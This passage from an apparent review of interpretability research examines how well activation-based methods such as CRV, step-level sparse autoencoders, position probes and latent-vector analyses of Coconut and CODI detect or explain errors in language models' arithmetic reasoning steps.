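| False-positive rate, CRV | 79.2% | 37.1% | 79.6% |
| False-positive rate, best other method | 88.4% | 63.3% | 86.3% |

CRV did best on all three datasets, but the methods it was compared with were weak. Most of them use no labelled examples. The only trained one, a linear probe on the average activation over a step, had an AUROC of 53 to 56. On two of the datasets, the probe worked best on the token embeddings, which the model has before it computes anything. A better probe might have narrowed the gap.

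### Most alarms are false

A classifier's usefulness also depends on the base rate, which is how often steps are wrong. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 arithmetic steps are wrong. At the threshold that catches 95% of errors, CRV would flag 95 of the 100 wrong steps and about 3,670 (37.1%) of the 9,900 right ones, so only about one in 40 flagged steps would be wrong. For half the flagged steps to be wrong, the false-positive rate would have to fall to just under 1%.

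The problem grows with the length of the chain. If false alarms occurred independently, a correct solution with ten steps would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. On GSM8K, where errors are more common, 7.8% of flagged steps would be wrong, compared with 6.6% of all steps, so an alarm would tell a reader almost nothing about whether a step is wrong.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Zhao and colleagues also measured the share of flagged steps that were wrong, averaged over all levels of sensitivity. It was 28.9% for arithmetic (1.2% if steps were flagged at random), 14.3% for GSM8K (6.6% at random) and 0.97% for Boolean expressions (0.2% at random). CRV could therefore help a person decide which steps to check first, but it couldn't reject steps by itself.

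Results on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers can hide this difficulty. If half of all arithmetic steps were wrong, 72% of CRV's alarms would be genuine instead of 2.5%, even though CRV's own error rates stayed the same. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses balanced data of this kind. It compares attribution graphs from models that answer using retrieved documents, with 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of several datasets, and finds that the graphs for right answers are deeper and more densely connected.

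### Recognising signs of error is not checking

Checking the step "14 + 7 = 21" requires knowing its inputs, operation and result, then confirming that the result follows and that the problem calls for this operation at this point. CRV's classifier receives none of this information, so it can learn only that certain counts and averages tend to accompany mistakes.

These patterns don't seem to reflect faulty inference in general, because a classifier trained on one kind of problem usually works poorly on another. After training on arithmetic, CRV's AUROC on GSM8K was 57.0, below the 62.6 of a method that needs no training. After training on Boolean expressions, it was 44.4, which is worse than guessing. Of the six transfers between datasets, only the one from arithmetic to Boolean expressions beat the best untrained method.

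The researchers also built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step in question. The AUROC was still 86.0 on arithmetic, and on GSM8K it was 70.3, the same as with the later graph. No written inference existed yet, so the classifier must have detected that a mistake was likely or that the model was already heading for one. Even the later graph starts from the last token of the step, so it explains the model's prediction of what comes next, not how the model computed the step's result.

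On arithmetic, the shape of the graph matters less than the activity and influence of its units. Leaving out the numbers about the graph's connections lowered the AUROC from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out those about the units' activity and influence lowered it to 88.3.

Zhao and colleagues also used CRV to find units whose activity they could change. Given (7 * ((5 + 9) + 7)), Llama correctly added 5 and 9 but then wrote "7 * 14 = 98", and its final answer was 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the graph showed that a last-layer unit the researchers associated with multiplication was very active. When they set this unit to zero, the model wrote "14 + 7 = 21" instead and reached the right answer, 147.

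The multiplication 7 * 14 = 98 is correct, and the step is wrong only because the parentheses require the addition first. Recognising that takes knowledge of the order of operations, which the researchers supplied. In their second example, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 * 9)) by subtracting 41 from −1, which gave −42. When they amplified a multiplication unit, the model correctly wrote "−1 * 41 = −41", so strong activity in such a unit is not by itself a sign of error. The two cases show that these units can influence which operation the model writes, but the researchers hand-picked these successes and give no success rate.

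They suggest that future verifiers could use what the units represent, for example by testing whether an addition unit is active when the inputs call for addition. That would be closer to checking a step. In the Eiffel Tower case, a verifier would compare the active city unit with a trusted list of landmark locations. Without such a list, it might miss the error if the model had learned from its training data that the tower is in London, because the graph could look entirely normal.

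### Encoding a whole step

The CRV classifier uses summary statistics, which leave out the content of a step. Ordinary SAEs represent content, but one token at a time, and they mix the information a step adds with information the model already had. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to encode only what the step adds.

The encoder is a small language model that reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, then turns its final activation into a sparse code. A second language model, the decoder, receives the problem, the earlier steps and the code, and has to reconstruct the current step. If an earlier step gave 14 and the current one is "14 + 7 = 21", the code has to indicate which numbers to add but doesn't need to store 14, because the decoder already has it in the earlier steps.

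To test whether the code leaves out the background, the researchers had the decoder use the code from one step to write a step in the context of another problem. Three AI judges rated how independent the result was from the original problem, and the average scores were all between 4.9 and 5 out of 5. However, the code is less sparse than an ordinary SAE's. On average, 29.0% of its units were active in the version built on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 15.7% in the one built on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with less than 0.1% in an SAE that uses 40 of 65,536 units. Separating the code from the background also doesn't guarantee that each unit represents a single property.

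A classifier trained on the codes predicted whether GSM8K steps were correct, with 78.6% accuracy for the Qwen version and 80.6% for the Llama version. Always choosing the more common label gave 70.5%, and combining an ordinary SAE's units over the whole step gave 74.4%. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the ordinary SAE reached 86.9%, slightly more than either step-level version.

The codes also predicted the length of a step to within about two tokens, while guessing the average length was off by 28 on GSM8K. This is expected, because the decoder needs such details to rewrite the step. But if wrong steps tend to be longer or begin differently, the correctness classifier could rely on that. Comparisons with the most common label and with ordinary SAEs don't rule this out. A classifier given only the length and first word would be a better baseline.

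Yang and colleagues conclude that language models at least partly know whether a step is correct as they generate it, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The encoder processes the step after it is complete, so it could pick up a mistake that wasn't detected during generation. The predictions still have some practical value. When the researchers used them to weight a vote among 16 sampled answers, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46.2% to 46.8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 16.6% to 19.4% for Llama-3.2-1B.

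### Position, wording and progress

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, studied where successive reasoning steps lie in activation space. They asked three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, recorded the activation just before each label, and trained linear classifiers to identify the step's number. The classifiers recognised the first step with over 99% accuracy in every layer. For the fifth step, accuracy was 58–77% at the lowest layer and passed 90% only after layer 6.

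The researchers checked whether the classifiers had only learned the format by running them, without retraining, on responses to a prompt that didn't ask for labelled steps. Their accuracy was 83–93%, and it stayed high for responses that used paragraphs or lists instead of step labels. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels reached only 59%. These controls make it unlikely that the wording of the labels explains the result, but they don't separate progress in the reasoning from position in the text. The fourth step always comes after the third, so an activation that encoded only how much the model had written would also help a classifier recognise the fourth step.

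A test for this would need steps that differ in content but not in position. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, came closer by labelling passages with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction or doing arithmetic. They then compared classifiers that received different information about each passage:

| Information given | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
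|---|---|
| Position in the chain | 71.8 |
| Words in the passage | 84.9 |
| Activations | 93.7 |

Wording alone accounts for about four fifths of the activations' lead over guessing. The rest seems to reflect the operation itself. The AUROC was still at least 91.6 among passages at similar positions, and 91.9 among passages with words typical of a different operation. The labels are somewhat noisy because they come from GPT-5, which matched the majority of human annotators in 64 of 84 cases. Jeong and colleagues found that the operations remain distinguishable, though less clearly, when the passage contains a factual error. An activation can therefore indicate that the model is doing arithmetic without indicating that the arithmetic is right.

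Correctness is harder to read from a model's activations than the kind of step. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from the end of the chain to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its AUROC was 85.2, compared with 64.9 for the number of steps alone and 76.5 for measures based on the model's output probabilities. With activations from the first two steps, the AUROC was only about 63. For a classifier from a single run, the AUROC fell from 87 to 73 on MATH-500 and 64 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It fell to 60 on GSM8K without the fixed format, although the problems were the same kind. The correctness signal therefore depends much more on the format than the signal for the step's number does.

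When this classifier predicted a failure, the researchers inserted the start of another step before the answer. This corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions the classifier flagged but made 14 correct ones wrong, so accuracy rose by 0.91 percentage points. Doing the same for every solution lowered accuracy by 1.59 points.

Early in a chain, a classifier can also do well by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations from this stage add little to a baseline that includes difficulty when comparing answers to different questions. They still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which is a fairer test because the difficulty is constant.

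Position needs a similar control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, for example, shuffles labels within each position to test probes that predict which activations from a chain will help a model answer when copied into another run. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so position didn't fully explain their success.

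Predicting that a chain will fail is easier than finding the step that makes it fail, so a probe can have a respectable AUROC for whole chains and still be unable to mark the wrong step. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), no single probe on a four-billion-parameter model located the failing step better than a simple rule based on the chain's length. The one probe tested on an eight-billion-parameter model did worse than the rule in every training run. The labels may partly explain these results, since they came from only 4 to 16 sampled continuations at every second step. A combination of probes did beat the rule under one weighting, so the activations may contain some information about where the chain fails.

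### Reasoning without written steps

Latent reasoning models carry out some of their steps without writing any words. Instead of picking a token after each forward pass, they feed the final activation back in as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes the loop as

$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $F$ is the transformer, $h_t$ is its last activation and $e_{t+1}$ is the next input. After a fixed number of rounds, often six, the model returns to writing and gives its answer.

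Coconut and CODI train such models on problems with written solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes its steps and gradually replaces them with latent ones. Its function $g$ passes the activation on unchanged. CODI trains latent and written reasoning side by side, matches their activations at a key token and uses a small network for $g$. Latent reasoning is appealing because it is faster. On GSM8k-Aug, an expanded version of GSM8K, a small GPT-2 model trained with CODI answered 42.2% of problems correctly with about 12 tokens per problem, compared with 41.6% and 31 tokens for written reasoning.

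A text verifier can't check latent steps because they are vectors, not text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first tested whether these steps affect the models' answers. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models gave almost the same answers when forced to respond with no latent steps. Replacing each latent vector with its average over many puzzles changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The models evidently don't need these vectors to answer the puzzles, although earlier work had suggested that they use them to explore several paths through a puzzle at once. On GSM8k-Aug, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 5.8 to 31.5 points, so the latent steps there do carry information about the problem.

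To check whether the vectors follow the expected solution, the researchers used the logit lens to list the ten highest-scoring tokens for each vector. In one problem, the model must work out how long Carmen spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. In Coconut's vectors, 30 appeared first, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum.

When the researchers allowed numbers from the question as inputs, they found a complete known solution in 65–93% of correctly answered problems and 24–36% of incorrectly answered ones, depending on the model. Solutions taken from unrelated problems matched only 2–8% of the time, even when the researchers counted the best of five. Longer solutions were harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2, the rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step solutions.

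### Testing a step by changing one number

A researcher checking a new answer has no known solution to compare it with, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also search for the steps without one. For each latent vector, they take the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. They then list every way to get that result by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing numbers from the question, earlier results and other high-ranked tokens.

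Different calculations can give the same result. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the answer is ten times their total. The top-ranked number in one of CODI's latent vectors was 17, which could come from either 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. The researchers therefore changed one number in the question and checked whether the top number in the same vector matched the new result of each calculation.

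The two candidates, 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10, both equal 17. Changing 5 to 3 would distinguish them, because the first would give 19 and the second 15, whereas changing 22 to 24 would make both give 19. Each candidate was tested three times; 22 − 5 passed all three tests and 5 + 22 − 10 passed one. The same procedure found 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390. The researchers could then join the three equations into a complete solution by working backwards from the answer.

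They applied the method to 460 problems whose numbers were all different and each took up a single token. For Coconut on GPT-2, the share of correct answers with a complete, verified solution depended on how many of the three tests each step had to pass:

| Tests each step had to pass | Correct answers with a verified solution |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 93% |
| 2 of 3 | 84% |
| 3 of 3 | 67% |

The share was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower for Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B than on GPT-2, so the method depends heavily on how a model stores its results. Even with the strictest criterion, the test itself may cause some failures, because changing a number can lead the model to solve the problem differently or miscalculate.

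These equations are more useful for checking than an error score, because a reader can compare them with the question. But the search considers only equations that are arithmetically true. If a model computed 22 − 5 as 16, the method would have to find some other way to reach 16 or leave a gap. It also can't check whether a true equation is the right one for the problem. In another question, Bailey receives $5 a week for eight weeks and ends with $100, and the goal is to find how much Bailey had at the start. Coconut correctly found 5 × 8 = 40 but then added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. The arithmetic in 100 + 40 = 140 is correct, as it was in "7 * 14 = 98".

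Changing the question tests whether these vectors contain the results, but not whether later computation uses them, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. They cite earlier work by Cywiński and others, who replaced activations in a CODI model and confirmed that it depends on the stored intermediate results. In three-step problems, the third and fifth latent vectors held the first two results.

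### Which latent steps matter

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one of the six latent step vectors in Coconut and CODI models to zero, let the model continue and counted how often its answer changed. The effect differed from step to step and was often largest in the middle. On GSM8K, removing a step changed at least 10–20% of answers in several models. On questions about everyday knowledge, it usually changed fewer than 10%. Larger models were less sensitive, but some of their steps still mattered more than others.

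These effects, like those of other deletions, are hard to interpret because other steps may contain the same information and the model does not normally receive a vector of zeros. An interchange intervention, which would replace the vector with one from a similar problem, would be a more precise test.

Li and colleagues altered one step, made the model answer after a later step, and measured how its probabilities for the right answer changed. In models that write out their reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next one. In latent models, many influences skipped steps, and in Coconut they often ran from an early step straight to the last. Six latent vectors in a row may therefore not be six successive inferences. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that training sets no direct target for the vectors in such models, so a vector need not hold exactly one step.

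It is also unclear at which step a latent model's answer is fixed. Li and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions on which repeated runs of the same model gave both answers. When they measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the usual answer format, one answer was much more probable from the first latent steps. When they read the same vectors in a separate, fixed context, both answers kept substantial probability until the last step. The vectors may therefore still contain the other answer after one has become more probable in the output. But a readout that suits the vectors poorly would also give the two answers similar probabilities, so the second result may partly reflect a poor readout.
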